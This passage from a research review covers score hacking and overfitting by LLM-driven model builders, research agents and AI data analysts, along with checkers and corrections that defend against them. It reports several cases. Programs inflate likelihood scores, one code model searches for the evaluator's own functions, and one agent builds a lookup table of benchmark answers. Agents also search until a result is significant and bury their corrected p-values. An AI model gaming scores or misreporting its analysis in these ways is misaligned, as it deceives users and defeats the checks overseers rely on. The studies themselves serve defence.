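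Held-out scores have the same weakness if the program supplies the density. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write Stan regressions, and the reward was the average over new data points of

log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

A constant that the program adds once cancels in this difference, but a term that grows with every observation doesn't. One program consisted only of the sum of the squared residuals, so its score rose as its predictions got worse. It scored 1,842, while the average program scored −2.86.

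This experiment provides less evidence about whether language models find such exploits unaided, because one of its system prompts recommended unnormalised terms as a "compact high-score pattern" and gave an example that scored the data twice. Karwowski and colleagues had checked that no example in the prompts was itself a high-scoring exploit, but the recommendation was still a hint. Exploits kept appearing during the run without clearly becoming more common, while the language model's output narrowed until only about 5 percent of its programs were distinct.

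### A language in which the total is always 1

The safe language that Karwowski and colleagues define is a small theoretical one, with three restrictions:

1. A program uses each data point exactly once, to score it against a distribution. After that, the value behaves like any other number.
2. A program can't add terms of its own to the score.
3. A program can't add densities together. It can mix them with weights that sum to 1.

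The first rule also stops a program from choosing between models based on the data. The program can still choose at random, which gives an ordinary mixture.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two observations. A safe program that scores y₁ and then y₂ has the marginal likelihood q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁). Integrating over y₂ first gives

∫∫ q(y₁) · q(y₂ | y₁) dy₂ dy₁ = ∫ q(y₁) · 1 dy₁ = 1

The inner integral is 1 because q(y₂ | y₁) is a proper distribution that the program fixed before using y₂. If the program had used y₂ to set q's parameters, the integral could have a different value. If it had scored y₁ twice, the outer integral would contain q(y₁)². Adding an extra term to the score would introduce a factor that nothing cancels.

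The full proof goes through every way of building a program in the language and shows that each preserves a total of 1. Unlike a list of known exploits, it therefore covers programs nobody has thought of yet, and it holds however hard a builder searches.

### Checking real programs

Restrictions are harder to enforce in real languages than in the theoretical one. SafePyMC, the researchers' checker for PyMC, inspects the compiled model before fitting and rejects added score terms, unrestricted custom densities and observations that aren't tied to the supplied data.

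SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a curated set and accepted the one honest program. This result was almost guaranteed, because the exploits came from the highest-scoring programs, which relied on `pm.Potential`, a feature SafePyMC bans. Judging by its three rules, SafePyMC would accept the program that copied the observed results into its predictions. On a larger set of 37,339 valid programs, it rejected all 116 that scored above 0. The researchers examined 108 of these numerically and found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86, leaving 22 unresolved.

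No checker for PyMC can be complete, because a PyMC program is Python code and can alter the model's internals while it runs. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, while writing cloud scheduling algorithms, produced a Python program that searched the chain of running functions for those belonging to the evaluator. The program then tried to use them to test candidate solutions and pick the best one.

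A check for corrupted scores wouldn't have helped there, because the program searched for a solution that really scored well. The researchers found the trick by reading the code, then discarded every result above 0.015 because genuine solutions reached only about 0.01. Such a cutoff misses any exploit that scores below it.

Stan's syntax is more restricted, so SafeStan, the researchers' prototype, can apply a stricter check before the program runs. Each observed variable must appear exactly once on the left of a sampling statement, with a built-in distribution, and the program can't use the variable before that statement. SafeStan also bans `target +=` and related commands.

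To test SafeStan during training, the researchers translated each generated PyMC program into Stan and penalised those that broke the rules. Over 12 steps, they penalised eight of 4,800 programs. Five of the eight contained `pm.Potential` only in a comment, and the other three broke a rule in working code.

A separate 12-step run used a language model, GPT-5.2, as the judge. It labelled 5 of 9,203 programs as likelihood hacking, and training penalised the three it labelled with a confidence of at least 0.8. The judge caught one of those programs from the structure of its code, which added log(1 + e^(−dn)) under the name "data_structure". If d is the number of outcomes, three, and n is at least 1, the term is less than 0.05, too small for the numerical test to flag.

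The paper's abstract claims that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure, but there is little evidence for this. The researchers computed M for samples of programs from several runs.

| Safeguard during training | Programs checked | Programs with M ≠ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 961 | 11 |
| Language-model judge | 420 | 0 |
| SafeStan-style gate | 218 | 0 |

Without a safeguard, 1.1 percent of programs failed. At that rate, all 218 programs would pass by luck about 8 percent of the time, and all 420 would pass less than 1 percent of the time. These figures assume that programs from the same run are independent, which they aren't. The SafeStan run also used a lighter version of the checker, without its full compiler check. In the body of the paper, Karwowski and colleagues claim only that the runs show the gates working inside a training loop and rejecting programs.

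### How many useful models does SafeStan exclude?

To estimate how many existing Stan models are compatible with SafeStan, the researchers collected 1,163 from textbooks, case studies and public collections, and asked a language model to translate each one. The language model left 315 unchanged and made small mechanical changes to 406, so 62 percent were compatible. The researchers ran the original and translated versions of these compatible models to confirm that the results matched.

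Two changes would raise the projected share to 79.5 percent. Replacing flat priors, which have infinite total mass, with very wide proper ones would admit 164 models. Ruling out flat priors also helps modellers, because a model with a flat prior has no valid marginal likelihood to compare. Giving Stan a built-in operator for mixtures would admit 40 more models. Stan users currently write mixtures with `target +=`, so SafeStan would almost certainly reject AutoStan's model for outliers.

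The remaining fifth includes hidden Markov models, survival models with censored times and the capture–recapture models that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Many of these sum over hidden states in hand-written code, and SafeStan can't distinguish a correct sum from an exploit. Karwowski and colleagues accept losing these models when a builder is optimising against the score, but consider the rules too strict for a modeller the user trusts.

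### What a normalised program can still get wrong

SafeStan's guarantees all concern the total mass M. The language would accept both the negative binomial model that ignored the two groups of patients and a straight line fitted to a curve, because each has a total mass of 1.

A builder that has seen the data can also type the answers into the program as constants. For heads, heads, tails, it could set the chances of heads to 0.999, 0.999 and 0.001. The log score is then −0.003, almost the maximum, and the total mass is exactly 1. The rules restrict how a program uses the data variable, but they don't show where a constant came from. Detecting memorised answers requires testing the program on data that the builder hasn't seen.

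The guarantee also applies only to the exact marginal likelihood, which most builders have to estimate. Karwowski and colleagues warn that numerical overflow can still corrupt a score, and that extending the approach to models that need approximate inference would give a builder new errors to exploit. They told their judge to look for programs that gamed the evaluator while keeping a proper density, and it flagged none, but three binary outcomes leave little room for such programs. The numerical test is also easy only at this size, since 30 binary outcomes would require checking more than a billion possible datasets.

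### AutoStan's scoring interface

AutoStan has the agent's Stan program compute the log densities that determine its score. The evaluation script passes the program the training data, the test predictors and the test responses. The program must return a vector called log_lik, with one log density per test point for each posterior draw, and the script uses these to calculate the NLPD. The agent can't read the test file, but its program receives the test responses every time it runs.

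One line of code that set every entry of log_lik to 100 would produce an NLPD of −100. Fitting the parameters to the test responses along with the training data would be a less obvious exploit, because it would give a believable score.

Dürr writes that over- or under-confident predictions can't game negative log predictive density (NLPD). This is true on average when the score uses a genuine probability density, but AutoStan doesn't check that log_lik contains one.

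He reports no exploitation, and the published scores show no sign of a large exploit, since none beat the oracle by more than 0.003. Nobody had trained the agent on this score. The Stan programs are public, so anyone can check how they compute log_lik.

An honest mistake could corrupt the score just as badly. Suppose the responses are around 100 and the agent models their logarithms with a normal distribution. The density of log y is y times the density of y, so the agent has to subtract log y when it computes log_lik. If it forgets, the NLPD improves by about 4.6, more than five times AutoStan's largest real gain from a single revision, and the loop would keep the change. SafeStan would reject a sampling statement for log y because it requires a plain variable on the left side. But AutoStan computes log_lik in a separate block of the program, so that block would need checking too.

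Predictive checks can have the same problem when the program supplies the simulations. *Model Discovery Agent* reproduces prompts for Box's loop in which the generated PyMC code returns the model, the posterior predictive draws and the sampler's output. If the code returned copies of the observed data as its draws, they would match the real data on any test statistic.

A safer design would not leave these calculations to the builder. For NLPD, the program could return a standard distribution and its parameters for each test point, and the script could compute the density without giving the program the responses. This would exclude any distribution the script doesn't support.

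Another option is to keep the interface and test it, much as Karwowski and colleagues did in their Stan experiment. The script would replace one test response with a grid of possible values, rerun the program for each value and check that the reported densities integrate to 1. This would expose both the constant of 100 and the forgotten log y. If a program also fitted its parameters to the test responses, its densities would integrate to more than 1, but with hundreds of training points the excess might be too small to notice.

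## How much do autonomous research agents overfit the scores they search on?

Autonomous research agents overfit their search scores by amounts ranging from almost nothing to more than half of the gain they report. They overfit least when the validation set is large, an outside program scores every candidate on the same hidden data, and the final test resembles the validation data. These agents build predictive models rather than Bayesian ones, but they run a similar loop of revising and checking, and researchers have measured their overfitting in more detail than that of Bayesian model builders.

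### The gap on MLE-bench

A research agent of this kind writes code that trains a predictive model, runs it, and revises it based on a validation score, which is computed on data held out from training. After the agent submits its final model, the organisers score it on a hidden test set. The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's validation score and its test score.

MLE-bench is a collection of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. It places each agent on the original leaderboard and awards medals by the competition's rules. Toledo and colleagues (2025) measured how medal rates changed when they chose each run's final submission in hindsight, by test score instead of validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

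No real selection rule could recover all of that. The best test score among many candidates is also partly luck, so the hindsight choice looks better than it is. But Toledo and colleagues also saw performance peak early and then decline as the search continued, which they attributed to overfitting.

### Taking the score out of the agent's hands

In those earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation split, wrote the code that computed its score and reported the result. AIRA2, a research agent built mainly at Meta, changes this procedure. It keeps a population of candidate programs, which eight language-model agents revise or combine in parallel.

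1. Before the search, the system splits the labelled data once, into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for the search score and 10 percent for the final choice.
2. Agents see the labels of the training part only. A separate program scores each candidate on the search part and returns a single number.
3. When the search ends, the system picks the candidate with the best score on the last part, which has played no role until then.

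Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with and without this procedure. They measured the agent's percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 means first place.

| Search time | Hidden, fixed evaluation | Agents report their own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

By these figures, the benefit is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the effect is large either way. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far too small to confirm that performance declines in a long search, but the two extra days of computing clearly added very little.

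### Memorised data, noise or bugs?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation caused the earlier trouble, and that the agents had not memorised the validation data. Their evidence is that test performance still improved throughout the 72 hours when they chose the final model by the search score, which the agents had been trying to raise. Choosing by the untouched 10 percent instead made only a marginal difference. If the search had been fitting quirks of the search data, test performance should eventually have fallen, and choosing by the untouched data should have produced better results. About 4 percentile points still separated the system's choice from the hindsight choice.

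This is good evidence against memorisation, at least for searches of this length. It is weaker evidence about which of the other causes mattered most, because the comparison changed several things at once. Without the new procedure, agents went back to choosing their own splits and computing and reporting their own scores. A version with fixed splits but self-reported scores would have helped separate the effect of noise from that of faulty scoring code.

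Scoring every candidate on the same test cases makes the best score less inflated, because the scores share much of their error. Suppose 100 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 80 percent and are scored on 1,000 test cases. If each classifier gets its own random cases, the best score is about 3.2 percentage points too high on average. If they all get the same cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the excess is only 1.0 point. An agent that draws a new split for each candidate loses this benefit, and in an evolutionary search the lucky candidate also becomes the parent of later ones.

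Bugs can do more damage than noise. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent's code stored the true outcomes as words but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible outcomes. The function found no matches and returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. The model was unremarkable, but a search that relies on such a score will rank it first indefinitely. The agent corrupted the score unintentionally, much like the forgotten log y in a Stan program. An outside scorer prevents this error.

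An outside scorer can't prevent every shortcut. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, where it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with 5 of those 11 results. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public answers and built a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. In the other four cases, the agent had trained on the benchmark's own test examples or used pretrained models whose training data probably included the benchmark or a closely related task.

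### Strategies that fit into a few words

Human researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years with less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, test whether this is because successful strategies are highly compressible. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores, but the final strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a network type, an optimiser and a learning-rate schedule. A short list can hold little information about one particular validation set, which limits how much it can overfit to that set. The same reasoning limits overfitting when a researcher receives only a few bits of feedback.

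Agents make this testable because, unlike people, they can start again with no memory of the search.

1. An explorer agent searches for a good model. It sees validation scores but not the validation data.
2. Whenever the explorer reaches a new best score, a second agent reads its logs and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only this description and the training data, and trains a model.
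4. The researchers compare the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

The experiments used Claude Opus in every role and eight datasets, which covered census records, gene expression, text, images and preference judgements. At both lengths, 38 of 41 descriptions let the reproducer come within 5 percent of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were on image tasks, where the description left out details the reproducer needed. In one language-modelling run, a description of 16 tokens was enough, but performance broke down at 8. Reproducers with an empty description only about matched the explorer's first attempt, so the short descriptions carried useful information.

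In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, not its score. On all eight datasets, it did at least as well on independent data as an explorer that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, which let them compute a margin of error for the explorer's own models. For the five classification tasks, the 95 percent margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and the observed gaps between validation and independent scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

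They also tried to make the test fail. They gave explorers the validation examples, told them to maximise validation performance by any means, and for some tasks shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The explorers soon trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the score on independent data. Reproducers given 128-token descriptions failed to match any of those 38 checkpoints, and also failed on 6 of the other 64.

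The test detects gross overfitting well, but its 5 percent allowance lets smaller amounts pass. A classifier with 94 percent accuracy could lose 4.7 percentage points and still pass. The four doubtful changes that AutoStan accepted on its large grouped dataset improved the NLPD by less than 0.2 percent in total, so no test with this allowance could show whether those improvements were real.

A short description can also include a modeling choice that scored well by luck. For example, "heavy-tailed errors, separate spread for each group" is only a few words long, but a reproducer that fitted this model to the same training data would get almost the same posterior, and therefore the same lucky score on the same test points. The strategy would pass the compression test even though the true process has neither feature.

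Short descriptions protect against overfitting only when the validation set is large, and even then the formal guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, the guarantee for a 32-token description has a margin of about 19 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is loose and treat the token limit as a practical measure of compression.

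The validation sets in the honest searches had at least 5,000 cases. Only the stress test, where the agents could train on the validation data, used smaller sets, down to 200 cases. The experiments therefore did not test how an honest agent behaves with a small validation set.

### Gains that stay inside the loop

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much more overfitting, but with a different kind of final test. In its loop, Claude Opus 4.7 edits a program for training or prompting a small language model, and the loop keeps each edit that improves the in-loop score. Every ten iterations, an audit evaluates the best program so far on tasks that the agent never sees, which need similar skills but come from different benchmarks. For example, when the in-loop score was accuracy on primary-school word problems, the audit used science questions and harder competition mathematics.

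The baseline was random search, which couldn't adapt to the scores because it drew its edits from a fixed collection that the language model wrote at the start. He et al. report the in-loop gain after 300 iterations and the share of that gain that carried over to the audit. Each audited gain below is the product of these two numbers.

| Task | Adaptive: in-loop gain | Share kept | Audited gain | Random: in-loop gain | Share kept | Audited gain |
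|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (nats per token) | 0.142 | 41% | 0.058 | 0.073 | 78% | 0.057 |
| Instruction tuning (points) | 8.9 | 46% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| Mathematical reasoning (points) | 11.7 | 38% | 4.4 | 5.6 | 74% | 4.1 |
| Prompt optimisation (points) | 9.4 | 49% | 4.6 | 5.0 | 79% | 4.0 |

The adaptive loop improved the scores it searched on about twice as much as random search did, but it improved the audited scores only slightly more, and those differences were well within the variation between runs.

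Some of the lost gain isn't overfitting in the statistical sense. An edit that really improves arithmetic may do nothing for science questions, and that also counts as a loss in the audit. Random search lost about a fifth to a quarter of its gain without adapting to anything, which roughly indicates the size of this effect. The adaptive loop lost a further 30 to 37 percent of its gain. The comparison is a little unfair, because the adaptive loop pushed the score further, and later gains may be more specific to a task than early ones. To check that the ratio tracks overfitting, He and colleagues also tested known-good edits and edits that help only the in-loop score, each in isolation. They report that the ranking of the methods held in all their robustness checks.

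In their logs of the pretraining task, the first 50 or so iterations mixed changes to the network, the data and the optimiser. By iteration 200, 74 percent of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings, for example by lengthening a warm-up from 200 steps to 220. Many of these edits slightly improved the in-loop score without changing the audit result. Across the tasks, the number of distinct kinds of edit fell by 50 to 70 percent over 500 iterations, although the code changes looked as varied as before. He and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the language model's tendency to make common edits, the higher acceptance rate of small adjustments, and a history of accepted edits that leads the model to make similar ones.

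They reduced the problem by favouring neglected kinds of edit, rejecting near-duplicates of recent edits, and going back to an earlier program when the gap between the in-loop and audited gains grew too large. With all three measures, the average share of the in-loop gain that survived the audit rose from 44 to 79 percent. On further tests that no part of the loop used, the share rose from 41 to 74 percent. The first two measures alone raised the audited share to 71 percent without using the audit results, while going back to earlier programs alone raised it to 67 percent. More varied proposals therefore helped at least as much as access to extra test data.

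### Overfitting without a loop

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether iteration explains all of this overfitting. The task was DNA motif discovery, which means finding short recurring patterns where a particular protein binds to DNA. Agents wrote algorithms for this task, and the score was the chance that an algorithm ranks a real binding sequence above a decoy, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The agents' search used a benchmark of 15 synthetic datasets. Afterwards, Smith scored the saved algorithms on 53 datasets with decoys from the human genome.

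Smith ran ten versions of an agent loop ten times each and compared them with one-shot draws, in which a fresh agent writes one algorithm and stops. On the small benchmark, the loop with the shortest prompt was clearly the best. Its runs averaged 0.891, compared with 0.803 for a loop that made the agent write down hypotheses, predictions and explanations. One run with the shortest prompt reached 0.999, while the best one-shot draw scored about 0.869.

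The advantage disappeared on the larger benchmark, where the best algorithm from the short-prompt loop scored 0.874, the best from the elaborate loop 0.877, and the best one-shot draw 0.876. Each is the highest of many held-out scores, so all three probably contain some luck, but they provide no evidence that a near-perfect score on the small benchmark produced a better algorithm. In one run of another version, the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the agent kept optimising for the small benchmark.

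Smith reports that selection alone reproduced this failure. Picking the top scorers from the one-shot pools, which no agent had revised, favoured algorithms that did not hold up, as regressional Goodhart predicts. One-shot draws ranged from 0.62 to 0.876 on the larger benchmark, so a misleading score could make a big difference to what the user received. Iteration can make this worse by reaching candidates that a single draw would rarely produce, such as the one that scored 0.999.

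Noise is probably only part of the explanation. An algorithm can suit synthetic data in ways that don't carry over to real genomes. It would then do equally well on 15 fresh synthetic datasets, because synthetic data doesn't test for that error.

### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in several ways at once, which makes a direct comparison of their percentages misleading.

| Study | Data behind the search score | Final test | Length of search | Outcome |
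|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | 10% of each competition's labelled data | Same competition | 72 hours, eight agents | Steady improvement once scoring was fixed and hidden |
| Bertran and colleagues | Usually 5,000 to 50,000 cases | Same source | Up to several hundred attempts | Little overfitting without access to the validation data |
| He and colleagues | Task-specific development data | Different benchmarks | 300 iterations | 38 to 49% of the gain carried over |
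| Smith | 15 synthetic datasets | 53 datasets with genomic decoys | 15 scored attempts, or one | Lead on the small benchmark disappeared |

The standard error of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of validation cases, so a score on 200 cases is five times as noisy as one on 5,000. In He and colleagues' instruction-tuning task, the in-loop score was a win rate on 500 examples, with a standard error of about 2 points. A loop that tries hundreds of edits against such a score can easily gain several points by chance.

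The length of a search alone explains little about how much an agent overfits. Some of Bertran and colleagues' explorers made hundreds of attempts without noticeable overfitting, whereas Smith found it among agents that made only one. A long search becomes risky once the large, real improvements have run out and most remaining changes are smaller than the noise. This fits He and colleagues' instruction-tuning runs, where the gap between in-loop and audited gains more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300.

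The amount of feedback matters less in practice than the theory might suggest. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, one bit per attempt was enough to find good models, because the useful changes had effects large enough to detect from whether the score improved. But a builder that keeps every change that raises the score also needs only one bit per attempt to accumulate noise. Coarse feedback limits worst-case overfitting, but only a larger validation set or a stricter rule for accepting changes makes small false gains rare.

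The largest differences between these studies may come from their choice of final test. Hambardzumyan et al. and Bertran et al. tested on data from the same source as the validation set, which measures how well a validation score predicts the score on new cases from that source. He et al. and Smith also tested whether the improvement held elsewhere. An agent can do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, so the studies' results can differ without contradicting each other.

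### How close is this to Bayesian model building?

Bayesian model builders usually work with much less data. AutoStan's test sets had between 30 and 200 cases, so their scores were roughly 5 to 13 times as noisy as scores on 5,000 comparable cases. The margin that Bertran and colleagues derive for one-bit feedback also grows when there are fewer cases. For the seventh improvement in 50 attempts, their basic formula gives 4.7 percentage points with 5,000 cases and 23.5 with 200. Like the earlier bound on feedback, the margin applies to the log score only if the loss is capped.

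The first revisions of a Bayesian model most resemble these successful searches. Replacing a straight line with the right curve can improve the score by far more than the noise, even on a small test set, and such gains should carry over to new data. Later revisions, such as adding a correlation or a heavier tail, are more like the late edits in He and colleagues' logs. AutoStan's limit of 20 models keeps this later stage short, but its models fit quickly enough that a user could easily let it run for hundreds.

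AutoStan's scoring procedure falls between the two that Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared. It scores all candidates on the same test set, so a candidate can't score higher just because the split changed, but each program still computes its own log densities.

Prior exposure may be a bigger problem for Bayesian benchmarks. Hambardzumyan et al. and Bertran et al. both warn that a language model may have seen the competition solutions or the validation data during training. The eight-schools and dugong datasets appear in textbooks and software manuals alongside recommended models. An agent that writes a good model for them may be remembering it, and there is no way to tell from the held-out score whether it remembered the model or discovered it.

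Some features of Bayesian modelling reduce the risk of overfitting. Sensible priors make it less likely that a model wins by luck, and a regression with a few parameters can fit less noise than a large neural network. A builder that sees only scores also can't train on the test cases, as Bertran and colleagues' agents did in the stress test.

AIRA2's remedy is hard to use on small datasets. Reserving 10 percent of the data for the search and another 10 percent for the final choice does little harm when there are 50,000 cases. But Li, Fox and Goodman's system modelled forty annual counts of peregrine falcons, so each part would contain only four. Cross-validation avoids this problem, but it leaves no data for an independent final choice.

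## Do AI analysts search until a result is significant, and can the search be corrected for?

AI analysts often search until a result is significant, though how often depends on the agent, the request and how much choice the task allows. Researchers can correct for the search by rerunning the agent on many subsets of the data. In simulations, this cut the rate of false findings from nearly 100 percent to about 5 percent. The correction takes hundreds of reruns per result, and no study appears to have tried it on predictive checks or held-out scores.

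The analysts here are coding agents that choose an outcome, a sample and a regression, then report whether some effect exists. The significance threshold works like any other visible check. An analysis passes if its p-value is below 0.05, and the agent can revise it if it fails.

### A p-value assumes a fixed analysis

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that some effect is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data, if that hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis is true and the analyst fixes the analysis in advance, a sound test gives p-values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so only 5 percent fall below 0.05.

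Choosing the analysis after seeing the data breaks this guarantee, much as choosing the best of many models inflates its score. This can happen even to an honest analyst who runs a single test, a problem Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, describe a study in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same dataset and reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. Neither the teams' prior beliefs nor their expertise explained the spread.

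Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example simple enough to solve exactly. An agent computes the p-value of analysis A and reports A with probability 1 − p, otherwise reporting something else. If A's null hypothesis is true, the agent reports A half the time, and the chance that a reported p-value is at most u is

2 · ∫₀ᵘ (1 − t) dt = 2u − u²

At u = 0.05, 2u − u² is 0.0975, so false findings are almost twice as common as they should be. Replacing each reported p with 2p − p² makes the p-values uniform again. No such formula exists for a real agent, but researchers can estimate one by rerunning the agent, because it is a program.

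### Four agents and a programme with no effect

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked an AI agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agent could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, which participants to include and the details of the regression.

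Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result on 54 percent of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna on 98 percent. Testing all nine outcomes at both dates and picking the best would give a significant result about 60 percent of the time if the 18 tests were independent. GPT-6-Luna must therefore have searched more widely, for example through subgroups or control variables.

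The tests themselves were sound. When the researchers ran programs that Luna had written for similar trials on new datasets with no effect, between 4.1 and 5.9 percent of the results were significant. A reader who inspected the finished code would therefore find nothing wrong.

A second experiment shows the search more directly. The researchers gave Luna the data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The researchers asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Across thousands of runs on subsets of the restaurants, Luna chose a given measure of employment, or a given set of controls, 2 to 12.6 times as often when that choice gave the lowest p-value. Yet AI reviewers judged up to 99.5 percent of the analyses methodologically sound. Each choice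 was defensible, but the calculation of the p-value did not account for how the agent had made it.

### How replay corrects the p-value

The correction that Gunsilius and colleagues propose measures how much more often the agent picks an analysis when its result looks good.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset once. It reports an analysis with p-value u and saves the code that computes it.
2. Software draws random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the saved code on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at most u.
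3. Fresh copies of the agent, with the same prompt and no memory of the first run, analyse some of the favourable subsamples and some of the others.
4. Each copy states the statistical model and null hypothesis it used. Only then does it see the original agent's description and decide whether the two match.
5. The researchers compute the share of matches among favourable subsamples, a₁, and among the others, a₀.

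The selection ratio and the corrected p-value are

λ = a₁ / (u · a₁ + (1 − u) · a₀)

corrected p = u · λ

The denominator is the agent's overall chance of picking this analysis when the null hypothesis is true, because a favourable p-value then occurs with probability u. If the results don't influence the agent's choice, a₁ equals a₀, so the ratio is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

The subsamples have to look like ordinary data because an agent may react to anything odd in its files. Drawing participants with replacement, for example, would create duplicates. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers began updating the documented sample size too.

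One of their applications used survey data on attitudes to welfare from 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt was written as if by a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to open a policy brief with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression for six attitudes and picked support for government help for the unemployed, because it had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123).

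The researchers replayed Luna on subsamples of 16 countries. It picked the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8 percent) and 32 of 500 others (6.4 percent), so

λ = 0.158 / (0.0123 · 0.158 + 0.9877 · 0.064) = 2.42

The corrected p-value is about 0.030, which is still significant. If the original p-value had been 0.02, the same ratio would have raised it to 0.048, just under the threshold. Luna wrote in its log that the extra regressions were a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". The replays, which didn't rely on that description, are evidence against it.

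### Error rates, power and cost

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on the simulated trials and on versions in which the programme did raise employment. The table shows how often each test found a significant effect, using 240 replays per analysis.

| Test | No effect | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna's reported p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
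| After replay correction | 2% | 49.5% | 87.9% |
| Employment test fixed in advance | 5% by design | 78.8% | 99.0% |

With 640 replays, five of 99 analyses (5.1 percent) produced a false finding, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 11 percent. The researchers also tested the correction on data from three published experiments, after shuffling or inventing the treatment so that it had no effect. On these data, the correction reduced the false finding rate from 97.1 to 5.9 percent.

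These rates partly reflect the limits of the replays. In the simulated trials, Luna picked its original analysis again on 10 percent of favourable subsamples but only 0.3 percent of the others, so 400 replays on the others yielded about one match on average. For 19 of the 99 analyses, the replays produced no matches, and the method treats such results as not significant. Where the researchers could estimate the ratio, its median was 19. At that ratio, a reported p-value must be below about 0.0026 to stay significant.

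The loss of power is also substantial. For the smaller effect, the correction found about half of the true results, while a test fixed in advance found nearly four fifths. Some of the difference arises because, in 12 of the 99 datasets, Luna chose an outcome that the programme hadn't affected.

Running the saved code takes almost no time, but every replay requires a complete agent session. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The immigration result needed 1,000 replays and the minimum-wage result needed 3,000. A rule that divides the replays efficiently between favourable and other subsamples reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five.

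### What the correction takes for granted

The method covers only the agent's own choices. It assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never changed it in response to results. If a user reads a disappointing report and asks for another, the replays don't include that step.

It also assumes that the agent's code computes what the agent claims and that the agent compares analyses correctly. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". A program that corrupted its own p-value would violate it. For the minimum-wage data, they had a stronger language model check Luna's matches.

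The subsampling requires independent units, such as whole countries or households, and the method doesn't cover dependence between years or neighbouring places. The agent must also pick the analysis often enough for it to recur in replays, which is unlikely with a prompt such as "find me something interesting".

The hardest assumption to verify is that the ratio on small subsamples applies to the full dataset. An effect three standard errors from zero with 2,000 participants is only about one standard error from zero with 200. The agent could pursue such an effect in the original run and miss it in the replays. Running more replays would give a more precise estimate of the ratio for 200 participants, but it wouldn't show what the ratio is for 2,000. Gunsilius and colleagues prove that the correction works in large samples if the ratio at the smaller size is at least as high as at the full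 size.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often correct, unprompted, for the number of tests they have run. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus did so for nearly all their significant findings and counted a median of more than 300 tests. Luna did so for 58 percent of its significant findings.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections, the usual tools, multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This is valid if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported. But an agent counts the tests it ran, and it would have run different ones if the data had been different.

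On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Sol reported 129 distinct analyses across all the replays, so the list of 26 was too short to be valid. Correcting for those 26 still made the result non-significant, and a valid list would have raised the p-value to 1. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053, because Sol's choice of this analysis depended only moderately on the result.

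The agents also put their corrections where a user who reads only the top of the report would usually miss them. They never returned the corrected p-value as the headline finding. Depending on the agent, only 7 to 25 percent of reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in their opening, and 31 to 85 percent opened without any concrete reason for doubt.

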